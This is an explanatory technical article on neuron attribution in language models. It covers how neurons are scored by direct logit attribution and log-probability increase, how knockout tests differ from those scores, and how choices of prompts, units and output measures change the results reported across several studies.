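# Ranking neurons by importance and measuring how much of a language model's behaviour the top ones account for

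## Background: what a neuron adds to a prediction

Neuron attribution is a method in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained neural networks. A language model predicts the next piece of a text and typically contains hundreds of thousands of small units called neurons. Researchers score each neuron's contribution to one prediction, rank the neurons by score, add up the top scores, and then disable the top neurons to see whether the model still makes the same prediction. In *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Yu and Ananiadou (2023) disabled the top 300 neurons for a factual prompt, and the correct answer lost about 99% of its probability.

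### From the prompt to the answer

Given the prompt "The capital of France is", a language model splits the text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which update these vectors one layer at a time. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, so information about "France" can reach the vector at "is", which the model uses to predict the next token. The feed-forward part, or MLP, processes each position separately.

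Each part computes a new vector and adds it to the one it receives. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum the residual stream. At any depth, it is the token's original vector plus the output of every layer so far. Whatever one layer adds stays available to all later layers, unless one of them cancels it by adding the opposite.

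A feed-forward layer is itself a sum over its neurons. Each neuron measures how well the current residual stream matches a fixed pattern and turns the result into one number, its activation. The activation scales a fixed vector, the neuron's output vector, and the scaled vector goes into the stream. With *a* for activations and *v* for output vectors:

feed-forward output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

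The output vectors are fixed after training, so only the activations change from prompt to prompt. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) treats each term of this sum as a separate small update to the prediction. Attention layers can be divided into similar units, which Yu and Ananiadou call attention neurons, but "neuron" alone usually means a feed-forward neuron.

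After the last layer, the model compares the final vector at "is" with one fixed vector *u* for every token in its vocabulary. The dot product of the two, divided by a factor *s* that normalises the size of the final vector, is the token's logit, or raw score. Since the final vector is a sum, the logit is a sum as well. The part of the "Paris" logit that comes from neuron *i* is

aᵢ (vᵢ · u) / s

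where *u* is now the vector for "Paris". Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, builds a whole accounting of predictions on this expression. There is one catch: *s* depends on everything in the stream. The parts add up exactly only if *s* keeps the value it had in the real run, a condition that McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, impose explicitly. The sign of each part matters too. A neuron whose output vector points away from "Paris" can still help the answer if its activation is negative, and in many recent models activations of both signs are common.

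The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total over the vocabulary. Contributions that add in the logits therefore don't add in the probabilities. Yu and Ananiadou illustrate this with a vocabulary of four tokens whose logits are 1, 2, 3 and 4, which gives probabilities of 3%, 9%, 24% and 64%. A neuron that adds 3 to the first logit and 1 to each of the others raises the first token's probability from 3% to 20%. A neuron that adds 6 to the first and 4 to each of the others has the same effect, because only differences between logits matter. Similarly, a neuron that raises the logit for "Paris" leaves its probability unchanged if it raises every other logit by the same amount. Yu and Ananiadou use their example to argue against Geva and colleagues, who had tied a neuron's effect on a token's probability to that token's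 own dot product.

Researchers therefore often measure one of two other quantities. The margin is the answer's logit minus that of its strongest competitor, so adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change it. Log probability is the natural logarithm of the answer's probability, which equals the answer's logit minus the logarithm of the softmax total. In the four-token example, the first token's logit rises by 3 but its log probability rises by only 1.8. Changes in log probability depend on the ratio between the old and new probabilities, so a fall from 20% to 10% lowers it by 0.69, as does a fall from 2% to 1%. Losing 99% of the probability lowers it by 4.6 from any starting point.

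One can also apply this last step to the stream after a middle layer, to see which token the model would rank highest if it stopped there. Early layers often give apparently unrelated tokens and later ones converge on the answer, although, according to *PatchLens* (2026), later layers may overwrite a token that ranks high midway. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes in detail how GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019, handles country-and-capital prompts. An attention head in layer 9 helps turn the country into its capital, but at the end of that layer the country's name is still more probable than the capital's. The next feed-forward layer adds a vector that points from the country toward the capital, and the capital becomes the more probable of the two for the first time.

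The sum has many terms. The smallest model in *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), usually called Llama-7B, has 32 layers and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide. Each feed-forward layer has 11,008 neurons, for a total of 352,256, or 86 output vectors for every dimension of the stream. Because there are more vectors than dimensions, they cannot all be linearly independent, and neurons can reinforce or cancel one another.

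### Scores and knockouts in a network of four neurons

An importance score is any number that estimates how much one neuron contributes to a chosen output. The expression above is one such score, and it measures the neuron's direct effect, which is what the neuron adds directly to the output while everything else stays the same. A neuron can also affect the output indirectly, by changing the activations of neurons in later layers. Its total effect is the change in the output when a researcher alters the neuron and lets the rest of the network respond. McGrath and colleagues take both definitions from causal inference. Researchers usually measure a total effect with a knockout, or ablation, in which they run the model again with the neuron's activation replaced by zero, its average over many inputs, or its value on some other input.

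An example with four neurons shows how much the two effects can differ. Suppose the vocabulary consists of "Paris" and "London", and their logits are 0 and 2 before any neuron contributes.

- **Trigger** has an activation of 1 on the prompt about France. It adds nothing to either logit, but the other three neurons depend on it.
- **Main** adds 3 times Trigger's activation to the logit of "Paris".
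- **Minor** adds 1 times Trigger's activation to the same logit.
- **Spare** sits in a later layer. It adds 3 times Trigger's activation, less whatever Main has already added, and never less than zero.

In the intact network Main adds 3, Minor adds 1 and Spare adds nothing, so "Paris" wins by 4 to 2. Scored by direct effect, Main holds 75% of the total, and Main and Minor together hold all of it. Zeroing various neurons gives these results:

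| Knocked out | Left running | Logit of "Paris" | Margin | Probability of "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | all four | 4 | +2 | 88% |
| Main | Trigger, Minor, Spare | 4 | +2 | 88% |
| Trigger | Main, Minor, Spare | 0 | −2 | 12% |
| Main, Minor | Trigger, Spare | 3 | +1 | 73% |
| Main, Spare | Trigger, Minor | 1 | −1 | 27% |
| Minor, Spare | Trigger, Main | 3 | +1 | 73% |
| Trigger, Spare | Main, Minor | 0 | −2 | 12% |

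Main has a direct effect of 3 and a total effect of zero, because Spare makes up the loss exactly. Trigger has a direct effect of zero and a total effect of 4.

A set of neurons is necessary if knocking it out destroys the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives knocking out all the other neurons under test. Trigger is necessary by itself. Main and Spare are necessary as a pair, though neither is on its own. Trigger and Main are sufficient together, as are Trigger and Spare, so there can be more than one sufficient set. Main and Minor together have 100% of the score but are neither necessary nor sufficient. The model still predicts "Paris" without them, and they cannot produce it alone because nothing activates them.

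Some researchers score a set on these tests instead of passing or failing it. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compute the fraction of the behaviour that remains when only the set is kept, and when only the set is removed. They measure both fractions relative to a baseline in which everything is knocked out. An ideal set scores 1 on the keeping test and 0 on the removal test. Measured by margin, Main and Minor together score 0 on the keeping test and 0.75 on the removal test, close to the worst possible result.

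The definition of sufficiency applies only to the neurons under test. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) found six neurons in six layers of Llama-3.1-8B that favour words beginning with a vowel after "an". They kept those six, plus four neurons that rank high on a large share of all prompts, and zeroed the rest of the 86,016 neurons in the same layers. The predictions mostly held. But attention and the feed-forward neurons of the other 26 layers ran as usual, so the six are sufficient only within their own layers. The six also somewhat resemble Main and Spare, because removing any one of them does almost no damage, while removing several at once can disrupt the prediction substantially.

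### Two questions in one measurement

Studies that rank neurons usually measure the top neurons' share of the summed score and how the prediction changes when those neurons are turned off. The share is calculated from scores taken in the intact model, but turning neurons off requires a new run, in which the remaining neurons may behave differently.

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) applies this arithmetic to 353,280 neurons. The top 1% held 39.7% of the positive attribution score, and the top 10% held 75.5%. These figures show that the scores are concentrated, but not whether the model could do without the top 1%. Main and Minor have a 100% share, yet "Paris" keeps a probability of 73% without them.

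The toy network is designed to make the gap as wide as possible, but the gap is real. Spare is a variant of a toy model by McGrath and colleagues, who also describe the opposite case, where a later component erases whatever an earlier one adds. The earlier component then has a large direct effect, but removing it changes nothing. They compared the direct effects of whole layers, not single neurons, with the effects of knocking those layers out, using factual prompts in a 7-billion-parameter model. The two measures correlated poorly except in the late layers, and the direct effect was larger for most prompts and layers.

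The number of important components also depends on how they are counted. For the median prediction of a small model that Oskin trained, 53 components (feed-forward neurons and attention channels together) made up 90% of the summed score, with signs kept. Removing the top 13 was enough to change the answer, and a separate search found sets of 8 that could produce the original answer.

### Origins

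The idea of scoring a unit by what happens without it is much older than language models. In 1989, Mozer and Smolensky's *Skeletonization* defined a unit's relevance as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it. They wanted to trim small networks until a person could describe them in a few rules. They thought the size of a unit's outgoing weights was a poor guide to its relevance, because the effects of large weights may cancel or reach units that are already near saturation. One of their test networks had four inputs and needed only the first. The weights on the first and third inputs were 3.15 and 0.83, a ratio of about four to one, while the relevances were 5.36 and 0.06.

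Measuring relevance this way required a full pass through the training data for every unit. Mozer and Smolensky therefore imagined scaling each unit's output by a coefficient that is 1 when the unit runs normally and 0 when it is removed. They used the slope of the error at 1 to estimate how much removing the unit would raise the error. Gradient-based scores for language models use much the same approximation.

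Their rankings depended on which measure of error they used. One network had a unit for a general rule, which covered 15 of 16 cases, and another for the exception. With absolute error, the rule unit scored 1.49 and the exception unit 0.17. With squared error, the rule unit scored slightly lower than the exception unit. They also reported, with some surprise, that a network often still met its performance criterion after losing a hidden unit, even without further training.

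The search for neurons that hold particular facts began around 2021. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021), Dai, Dong and colleagues traced facts such as the capital of Ireland to about four neurons each. Suppressing those neurons cut the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average.

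## Choosing the prompts, the units and the output to explain

Dai and colleagues traced a fact to about four neurons, while Yu and Ananiadou disabled 300. Counts like these depend partly on choices researchers make before scoring anything: which prompts to study, what to count as one unit, and which output value the scores should explain.

### Prompts

Yu and Ananiadou drew their prompts from TriviaQA questions whose answer is a language, capital, country, colour, number or month. They kept a prompt only if the correct word was among the model's ten most probable next tokens and ranked above every other word of its type. If the answer was "Paris", for example, it had to rank above "London", but "the" could rank higher. This left 1,350 prompts for GPT2-large and 3,141 for Llama-7B.

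The filter excludes facts the model hasn't learned, and also cases where it ranks a wrong capital or month above the correct one. The results therefore apply only to facts where the model ranks the correct answer above the alternatives, and don't show which neurons are responsible when it gets a fact wrong.

However, the filter does not require the correct word to be the model's top prediction. The correct word had an average probability of only 7.1% in GPT2-large and 21.5% in Llama-7B. Yu and Ananiadou also report an average reciprocal rank, which counts a first place as 1, a second place as 1/2 and so on, of 0.361 for GPT2-large and 0.551 for Llama-7B. Every answer that passed the filter scores at least 1/10, so the correct word came first on at most 29% of the GPT2-large prompts and about half of the Llama-7B prompts. On the rest, the knockout lowered the probability of a word that the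 model had not ranked first even before the knockout.

Oskin instead always explained the model's own first choice of token, right or wrong, and required it to have a probability of at least 30%. The GPT2-large prompts averaged 7.1%, so fewer than a quarter of them could have met that condition. Oskin found that confident predictions depend on fewer components, so a lower threshold would have produced a higher count from the same model with the same method. Two counts are therefore comparable only if the predictions behind them are about equally confident.

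A model may fail most of the questions in a whole benchmark, which makes it hard to say what the top-ranked neurons contribute. Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, ranked neurons in seven models on seven benchmarks, three of them legal and the others covering mathematics, medicine, physical common sense and translation. They don't mention keeping only questions that the model can answer. On the common-sense benchmark, which offers two options per question, Gemma-4-E4B was right 0.76% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the model was presumably not answering in the expected format. GPT-OSS-20B scored 11% on the same benchmark when intact, 39% with random neurons knocked out and 23% with its top-ranked neurons knocked out.

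Another option is to choose prompts in pairs. Arora and colleagues used sentence openings that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, such as "The parent" and "The parents", which call for "is" and "are". Their score multiplies the difference between a neuron's activations on the two prompts by an estimate of how strongly the output depends on that neuron. A neuron that is equally active on both prompts scores zero, even if the model couldn't produce a verb without it.

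For questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", Arora and colleagues had no second prompt, so they compared each activation with zero. Twelve neurons, each in a different layer, appeared in the results for every dataset and at many positions in the text. The researchers removed these neurons by hand, reasoning that neurons that are always active do little to explain a particular task. A well-matched second prompt would have removed them automatically. Whether these neurons are important depends on whether the goal is to explain why the model outputs "Austin" rather than another city, or why it outputs anything sensible at all.

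### Units

A feed-forward layer of Llama-7B computes 11,008 activations and combines them into an output of 4,096 numbers. Either set could serve as the units, and earlier studies that compared neurons with learned features often used the output coordinates. Arora and colleagues tried both on the subject-verb sentences in Llama-3.1-8B. They needed about 100 times fewer activations than output coordinates to preserve the model's choice of verb to a similar degree. The ratio was about the same in Gemma-2-2B.

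They attribute this to the nonlinearity, which acts on each activation separately. Suppose a layer has two neurons and a nonlinearity that replaces negative numbers with zero. Inputs of 1 and −1 become 1 and 0. Rotating the pair of inputs counterclockwise by 45 degrees, applying the nonlinearity and rotating back gives 1 and −1 instead. Because rotation changes what the layer computes, the individual neurons are a special set of axes, which can lead training to align useful functions with them.

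The architecture does not single out the output coordinates in this way, so they are not what Elhage and colleagues call a privileged basis. Later layers of a Llama model take weighted sums of the residual stream's coordinates, after a normalisation whose scaling depends only on the stream's overall size. Rotating the whole stream and adjusting every weight matrix to match would change the coordinates but leave the model's behaviour the same, so there is no particular reason for a single coordinate to have its own function. A typical output vector has non-zero entries in nearly all coordinates, and preserving the effect of one neuron can take thousands of them.

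Arora and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, but the scores fit it. Scores for activations varied more and had more extreme values, so fewer units were needed to reach a given sum. The choice of unit also changed where the important units seemed to be. Nearly all the important output coordinates were in the last two layers, while the important activations were spread more evenly across the layers.

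Attention neurons are a less natural unit than feed-forward neurons. An attention head in Llama-7B computes 128 numbers from the vector at each position it attends to, weights them by the amount of attention, and multiplies each by a fixed output vector. Yu and Ananiadou treat each of these 128 channels as a neuron because, like a feed-forward neuron, it contributes a number times a fixed vector. But unlike feed-forward neurons, the channels don't each pass through a nonlinearity, so one could rotate a head's 128 channels and reverse the rotation in the output vectors without changing the model's output.

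There is also the question of how often to count a neuron that is active at several positions. Yu and Ananiadou count an attention neuron once for each position it draws on. For a prompt of ten tokens, the final vector in Llama-7B is then a sum of

32 × (10 × 4,096 + 11,008) = 1,662,976

neuron terms plus the token's original vector. Only 352,256 of the terms come from feed-forward neurons, and a longer prompt adds more attention terms although the model stays the same. Oskin adds up each channel over all the positions it draws on and counts it once. One can merge further and count whole heads, which have 64 channels each in the model that Oskin trained. The number of components behind 90% of a typical prediction then drops from 53 to 24, and attention's share of them rises from 27% to 45%.

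A feed-forward neuron has a direct effect on the answer only at the last position, so a ranking by direct effect counts it once. Scores that count effects through later layers also include neurons at earlier positions, and Arora and colleagues treat one neuron at two positions as two units. In sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", neuron 12,056 of layer 19, which responds to plural subjects, appears three times: at "secretaries" with a score of 0.151, at "near" with 0.037 and at "cars" with 0.091. Eight of the 14 neurons they list for the subject noun appear again at a later word, so their circuit of 500 units for these sentences contains fewer than 500 different neurons.

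Onami and colleagues use a still wider pool. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct it contains about 1.1 million units, more than twice the model's 458,752 feed-forward neurons, and they select the top 0.5%, or 5,570 units. The pool includes coordinates of the queries and keys, the vectors that determine which positions a head attends to, and many of the top-ranked units in this model are query or key coordinates. A ranking by direct effect cannot include them, because queries and keys add nothing to the residual stream directly.

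Some earlier studies found the important neurons in the middle feed-forward layers. Onami and colleagues did not consistently find them there, and suggest that their long, complex inputs are the reason. But two Gemma models showed a mild concentration in those layers on the same benchmarks. Differences between models, and the wider choice of units, may explain at least as much of the discrepancy.

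### The output

Researchers can score neurons by their effect on the answer's logit, probability or log probability, its margin over the strongest competitor, or a logit difference, which is the answer's logit minus that of one competitor chosen in advance. Suppose the candidates are "Paris", "London" and "the", with logits of 4, 2 and 3. The table shows how much knocking out a single neuron lowers each measure, assuming nothing else changes.

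| What the neuron does | Logit of "Paris" | "Paris" minus "London" | Margin | Probability | Log probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adds 2 to "Paris" | 2 | 2 | 2 | 45 points | 1.14 |
| adds 2 to "Paris" and "London" | 2 | 0 | 2 | 41 points | 0.94 |
| adds 2 to all three | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| takes 2 from "the" | 0 | 0 | 2 | 41 points | 0.94 |

The logit gives full credit to the neuron in the third row, which has no influence on the prediction, and none to the neuron in the last row, without which the model would predict "the". The logit difference credits only the neuron that separates "Paris" from "London", which can be what a researcher wants. Arora and colleagues, for example, subtract the logit of the wrong verb form from that of the right one, which removes everything that favours verbs in general. But a logit difference can fail to show that the model no longer predicts the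 right answer. Without the neuron in the second row, "Paris" still leads "London" by 2 while the model predicts "the".

For the questions about capitals, Arora and colleagues used the sum of the five highest logits as the output to explain. A neuron that raises all five equally gets five times the credit it would get for raising one, even though it leaves their order unchanged. Like the comparison with zero, this choice favours neurons that do much the same thing on every prompt.

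Probability and log probability rank the neurons in the table in the same order, but they can rank neurons differently when those neurons act at different depths. Yu and Ananiadou scored each feed-forward neuron by how much its vector raises the answer's probability when added to the residual stream at its own layer, then did the same with log probability. In Llama-7B, the top neurons by probability were all between layer 23 and layer 31, which is the model's last. The top neurons by log probability ranged from layer 17 to layer 31.

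To find out why, Yu and Ananiadou moved in 60 equal steps from the vector that enters the first layer to the final vector, and calculated the answer's probability at each step. Log probability rose fairly steadily over the first 40 steps, whereas probability rose steadily only in the last 20. Log probability depends on ratios, so a rise from 0.01% to 1%, which is a hundredfold increase, counts for more than a rise from 20% to 60%, which is threefold. Measured in probability, the first rise is less than one percentage point and the second is 40. Scoring by probability therefore favours neurons that act when the answer is already likely.

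In a test, ranking neurons using log probability worked slightly better than using probability. Disabling the top ten feed-forward neurons for each prompt lowered the average probability in Llama-7B from 21.5% to 9.2% with the log probability ranking, and to 10.0% with the probability ranking. Yu and Ananiadou adopted log probability, though they suspect that it underestimates the importance of the deepest layers.

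The raw logit can also mislead when researchers remove neurons. Oskin explains that a knockout usually shrinks the residual stream, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number *s* and all the logits grow. Suppose that before normalisation the answer has a value of 200 and its strongest competitor 180. If *s* is 10, their logits are 20 and 18. Knocking out a neuron that contributes 12 to the answer lowers its value to 188, and if *s* also falls to 9, the logits become 20.9 and 20.0. The answer's logit has risen even though the neuron supported the answer, but its margin over the competitor has fallen from 2 to 0.9, which correctly shows the damage.

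A smaller *s* scales up the logits, and so the margin too, whereas Oskin treats the inflation as a shift common to all logits, which the margin and log probability would both cancel. In the example, the margin would have been 0.8 if *s* had stayed at 10. But a smaller *s* cannot change which token is ahead, and the margin reaches zero exactly when the prediction changes.

How much this matters varies by model. In the model Oskin trained, the raw logit and the margin differed on whether a typical knockout helped or hurt the answer in only 3% of cases. The figure was 30% in OLMo-2 1B and 39% in GPT-2. In these last two models, removing more components sometimes appeared to do less damage when measured by the raw logit, but never when measured by the margin.

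### One set per prompt or one per task

Yu and Ananiadou disabled a different set of 300 neurons for each prompt. To measure how much the sets overlap, they counted the neurons that ranked in the top 300 on more than half of the prompts of one type. For value neurons, which contribute directly to the answer, the average was 14.1% of the 300 in Llama-7B, or only about 42 neurons, and 27.6% in GPT2-large. The neurons that activate the value neurons overlapped even less, at 5.2% in Llama-7B and 15.7% in GPT2-large.

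The counts behind these averages vary widely by type of answer. In Llama-7B, 13 value neurons recurred for languages, 18 for capitals and 21 for countries, but 84 for numbers and 95 for months. Only 23 recurred for colours, even though there are few common colours, so the repetition of the same twelve answers may not fully explain the high count for months. Overlap is even smaller across predictions that are not grouped by type. In the eleven models for which Oskin reports the figure, between 71% and 82% of the components that appeared in any prediction's set appeared in only one.

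A task can therefore involve many neurons even if each prompt involves only a few. To get one set for a task, Onami and colleagues average each neuron's score over many prompts and take the top 0.5%. A neuron that scores 1 on each of ten prompts has the same average as one that scores 10 on a single prompt and zero on the rest. The output measure also affects how much each prompt counts. Onami and colleagues use the slope of the answer's probability, which equals the probability times the slope of its logarithm. If the slopes of the logarithm are the same, a prompt on which the answer has a probability of 50% counts fifty times as much as one on which it has 1%.

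Researchers need to choose a task-wide set of neurons on some prompts and test it on others. With hundreds of thousands of candidates, some neurons will rank highly because they respond to a name or phrase that happens to be common in the sample. Disabling them would hurt performance on those same prompts and make the set look better than it is. On new prompts, only neurons that serve the task more generally should still matter. Onami and colleagues therefore split each benchmark in two. Arora and colleagues chose their neurons on 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 others, but the new pairs followed the same templates, so they tested new words more than new kinds of sentence. When Yu and Ananiadou score and disable neurons on the same prompt, the result is valid for that prompt but doesn't show that the neurons matter for capitals in general.

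Testing a set on new prompts from the same benchmark still can't show whether it is specific to its task. Onami and colleagues found 2,055 units of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in the top 0.5% for all seven of their tasks, or 37% of each set. By chance there would be none. Qwen3-8B had only 316 shared units, about 6% of each set, but disabling the set for one task brought performance on nearly all the other tasks close to zero as well. After the researchers removed the shared units, disabling a set mostly affected only its own task. Gemma-3-12B had 1,310 shared units, 14% of each set, but its sets were fairly specific even with those units included. The size of the overlap is therefore a poor guide to how much disabling a set harms other tasks.

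## Scoring neurons by what they write toward the answer

Knocking out the feed-forward neurons of Llama-7B one at a time would take 352,256 runs of the model for a single prompt. It takes much less compute to run the model once, record every activation, and use the weights to calculate how far each neuron's output moves the prediction toward the answer. Yu and Ananiadou call such methods static.

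### Direct logit attribution

The simplest static score, direct logit attribution, is the neuron's own part of the answer's logit, aᵢ (vᵢ · u) / s. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4, its output vector has a dot product of 1.5 with the vector for "Paris", and s is 10. The neuron contributes 4 × 1.5 / 10 = 0.6 to the logit of "Paris". A very active neuron contributes nothing if its output vector is perpendicular to the vector for "Paris".

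McGrath and colleagues subtract the average over the vocabulary from each logit to avoid crediting a neuron that raises every token equally, and Oskin builds the same correction into the answer's vector. But that average covers tens of thousands of tokens, most of which are never serious candidates, so a neuron that raises only "Paris" and "London", by the same amount, still gets almost full credit.

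A high-scoring neuron may not pick out the answer by itself. In the model Oskin trained, only 0.1% of components promote a single token. The others promote groups such as first names or units of measurement. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, a typical contributor's output has an alignment of 0.07 with the direction that would produce the predicted token. The strongest contributor's output has an alignment of 0.156, and the sum of the contributions reaches 0.45.

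### Log-probability increase

Yu and Ananiadou wanted a score that also reflects what a neuron does to the answer's competitors and what the residual stream already contains. Let *x* be the stream just before a feed-forward layer adds its output. For a neuron with activation *a* and output vector *v*, the score is

log p(answer | x + av) − log p(answer | x)

Here *p* is the probability the model would give the answer if it applied its output matrix (the vectors *u* for all tokens) directly to that state. For an attention neuron, *x* is the state that enters the layer. The published formula leaves out the final normalisation.

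Writing out the softmax shows how this differs from direct logit attribution. Let bⱼ = a(v · uⱼ) be the amount the neuron adds to the logit of token *j*, and let pⱼ be that token's probability before the neuron acts. The score then equals

b(answer) − log(Σ pⱼ e^bⱼ)

The first term is the direct logit attribution, without *s*. The second is a deduction for what the neuron adds to logits across the whole vocabulary. A neuron that adds 2 to every logit has a deduction of exactly 2 and scores zero. For small contributions, the deduction is close to the probability-weighted average of the bⱼ, so raising a likely competitor's logit lowers the neuron's score far more than raising an unlikely one's by the same amount.

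In Yu and Ananiadou's four-token example, where the logits are 1, 2, 3 and 4, the first token has a probability of 0.032. Take it as the answer, and a neuron that adds 3 to its logit and 1 to each of the others. The sum is 0.032 × e³ + 0.968 × e¹ ≈ 3.28, whose logarithm is 1.19, so the score is 3 − 1.19 = 1.81. The table adds three of their other cases:

| Added to the four logits | New probability of the first token | Score for the first token |
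|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 1, 1 | 0.197 | 1.81 |
| 6, 2, 2, 2 | 0.644 | 3.00 |
| −6, −2, −2, −2 | 0.0006 | −3.97 |
| 1, 1, 1, 3 | 0.006 | −1.63 |

The neuron in the last row raises the answer's logit by 1, so its direct logit attribution is positive, but it makes the answer less likely because it raises the strongest competitor's logit by 3. The second row shows the first neuron with its activation doubled, which less than doubles the score. Yu and Ananiadou wanted scores that roughly add so that they could combine neurons, but the separate scores of two copies of the first neuron sum to 3.63, while the two copies together score only 3.00.

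The softmax also shows how strongly plain probability increase favours the last layers. If a neuron raises only the answer's logit, by a small amount δ, the answer's probability *p* rises by about p(1 − p)δ and its log probability by about (1 − p)δ. The same δ therefore raises the probability 2,500 times as much when *p* is 50% as when *p* is 0.01%. The log-probability score has a milder bias in the other direction, because its factor of 1 − p stays near 1 while the answer is unlikely but drops to 0.1 when *p* reaches 90%. This fits Yu and Ananiadou's suspicion that their score underrates the deepest layers.

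### Comparing eight static scores

Yu and Ananiadou ranked feed-forward neurons by eight static scores, zeroed the top ten for each prompt and ran the model again. The table gives the average probability of the correct answer afterwards. For "Rank", they multiplied the neuron's output vector by the output matrix and took the answer's position among all tokens.

| Score used for the ranking | GPT2-large | Llama-7B |
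|---|---|---|
| no knockout | 7.1% | 21.5% |
| log-probability increase | 3.4% | 9.2% |
| log probability from the neuron's vector alone | 3.6% | 10.8% |
| probability increase | 3.7% | 10.0% |
| activation size × 1/rank | 4.0% | 13.0% |
| 1/rank | 5.8% | 18.1% |
| length of output vector | 7.1% | 21.3% |
| activation size × length of output vector | 8.1% | 22.6% |
| activation size | 8.6% | 22.9% |

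In Llama-7B, ten well-chosen neurons out of 352,256 account for more than half of the answer's probability. Zeroing neurons chosen by activation size or vector length did not make the answer less likely, and in several cases made it slightly more likely. In GPT2-large, zeroing the ten most active neurons raised the answer's average reciprocal rank from 0.361 to 0.439. Yu and Ananiadou point out that many strongly active neurons may promote competing tokens.

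The table doesn't include direct logit attribution, but it has a close equivalent, the log probability from the neuron's vector alone, which applies the softmax as if the stream contained nothing else. For weak vectors, this gives nearly the same ranking as direct logit attribution with the vocabulary average subtracted. The log-probability increase did better, but only by 0.2 percentage points in GPT2-large and 1.6 in Llama-7B, and Yu and Ananiadou give no error margins. The gap between the scores that depend on the answer and those that don't is much larger.

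This gap might reflect how the components were chosen, since removing ones that push toward the answer should make the answer less likely. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) tests this on attention heads, in a task where the model has to find a fact in a long text. Some heads contributed strongly to the correct answer but drew mainly on positions away from the relevant passage. Disabling them did about as little damage as disabling random heads, while disabling heads that drew on the passage made performance fall steeply. A large push toward the answer was therefore not enough to make a head important. Yu and Ananiadou's comparison of neurons has no equivalent control, so it shows which score best predicts a fall in the answer's probability, but not whether the chosen neurons retrieve the fact.

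Two later studies found that activation size is a poor guide to a neuron's importance. Shilov and colleagues used different scores to find groups of neurons that often rank high together in Llama-3.1-8B. For each score, they counted the prompts on which some group was both necessary and sufficient within at least one layer. Groups based on activation size met this test on 2.72% of prompts, and multiplying activation size by the length of the neuron's output vector gave 2.74%. A control that shuffled neurons between groups gave 2.91%. A gradient score, which multiplies activation size by the sensitivity of the prediction to that activation, gave 9.94%.

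Oskin measured how specific the damage was by dividing the fall in the predicted token's logit by the average change in the other tokens' logits. Removing 64 components gave a ratio of 5.5 when they were ranked by direct contribution and 2.7 when they were ranked by activation size, since removing the most active components disturbs the whole distribution. Ranking by the absolute value of the contribution gave 3.2, partly because it also selects components that push against the token, and removing those can raise its logit.

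### A conflicting result on hate speech

In *NEAT*, Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025) compared most of the same scores in GPT2-large, using hateful Wikipedia comments instead of factual questions. They zeroed the top ten neurons by each score and measured the probability of the last token of each sentence. The average probability was 0.7% after zeroing the neurons ranked highest by activation size, compared with 10.0% for those ranked highest by log-probability increase. This seems to reverse the earlier result.

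But the test used only ten sentences, and the other two measures favour log-probability increase. The average reciprocal rank was 0.180 with activation size and 0.102 with log-probability increase, and the average log probabilities were −5.2 and −10.9. The figures for log-probability increase would fit a case where nine predictions were ruined and one stayed almost intact, since that one sentence would bring both the average probability and the average reciprocal rank to about 0.1. Log-probability increase therefore probably found the more damaging neurons on most sentences. Kavuri and colleagues also redefined the score as the fall in log probability when a neuron is knocked out, so they did not test Yu and Ananiadou's formula as published.

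Activation size worked surprisingly well here, given that it did nothing on factual prompts. The model was probably almost certain of these last tokens, since their average probability was still 98.7% after zeroing ten neurons chosen by vector length. The most active neurons may matter for near-certain predictions whatever the subject. The comparison doesn't include a test on harmless text, which would have helped to settle this.

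The same gap makes Kavuri and colleagues' method hard to judge. They average the model's last-layer states over 2,000 hateful sentences and feed the average back in as if it were a token's vector. They then score each neuron by the absolute changes that removing it causes in the log probabilities of a list of hate words. This gives one set of neurons for all sentences. Zeroing the top ten lowered the probability of the last token to 0.0005% on average. That is below the 0.002% that a uniform guess among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give it, which suggests general damage at least as much as the loss of one concept.

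Their test on gender is more informative. Zeroing one neuron chosen for female stereotypes cut accuracy on women's biographies from 95% to 14%, while accuracy on men's stayed at 98%. The model counted as correct if it gave more total probability to words of the right gender, so one neuron can shift that balance a long way.

### Value neurons and query neurons

All the scores so far measure what a neuron adds directly to the prediction, so in the four-neuron network they would be high for Main and low for Trigger. Yu and Ananiadou call neurons like Main "value neurons" and the neurons that activate them, like Trigger, "query neurons", though a neuron can be both.

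To find query neurons, they work backwards from the value neurons. A feed-forward neuron's activation depends on the dot product between the residual stream and a fixed input vector *k*. Since the stream is a sum, this dot product is a sum too, and the part that comes from an earlier neuron *i* is

aᵢ (vᵢ · k)

This is the same calculation as direct logit attribution, with the value neuron's input vector in place of the answer's vector. It ignores the nonlinearity that turns the dot product into an activation, but Yu and Ananiadou expect this omission to have little effect on the ranking. In Llama-7B, the formula also leaves out one of the two such dot products that each feed-forward neuron multiplies together. Attention value neurons have no nonlinearity of their own, so the split is exact for them, apart from the normalisation before the layer and changes in where the head attends.

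Yu and Ananiadou found that middle and deep attention layers do most to activate the top feed-forward value neurons. The attention value neurons get their input mainly from feed-forward neurons in shallow and middle layers. In Llama-7B, attention layers 16, 18, 19 and 21 both activate later value neurons and contribute directly to the answer when it is a country, capital or language.

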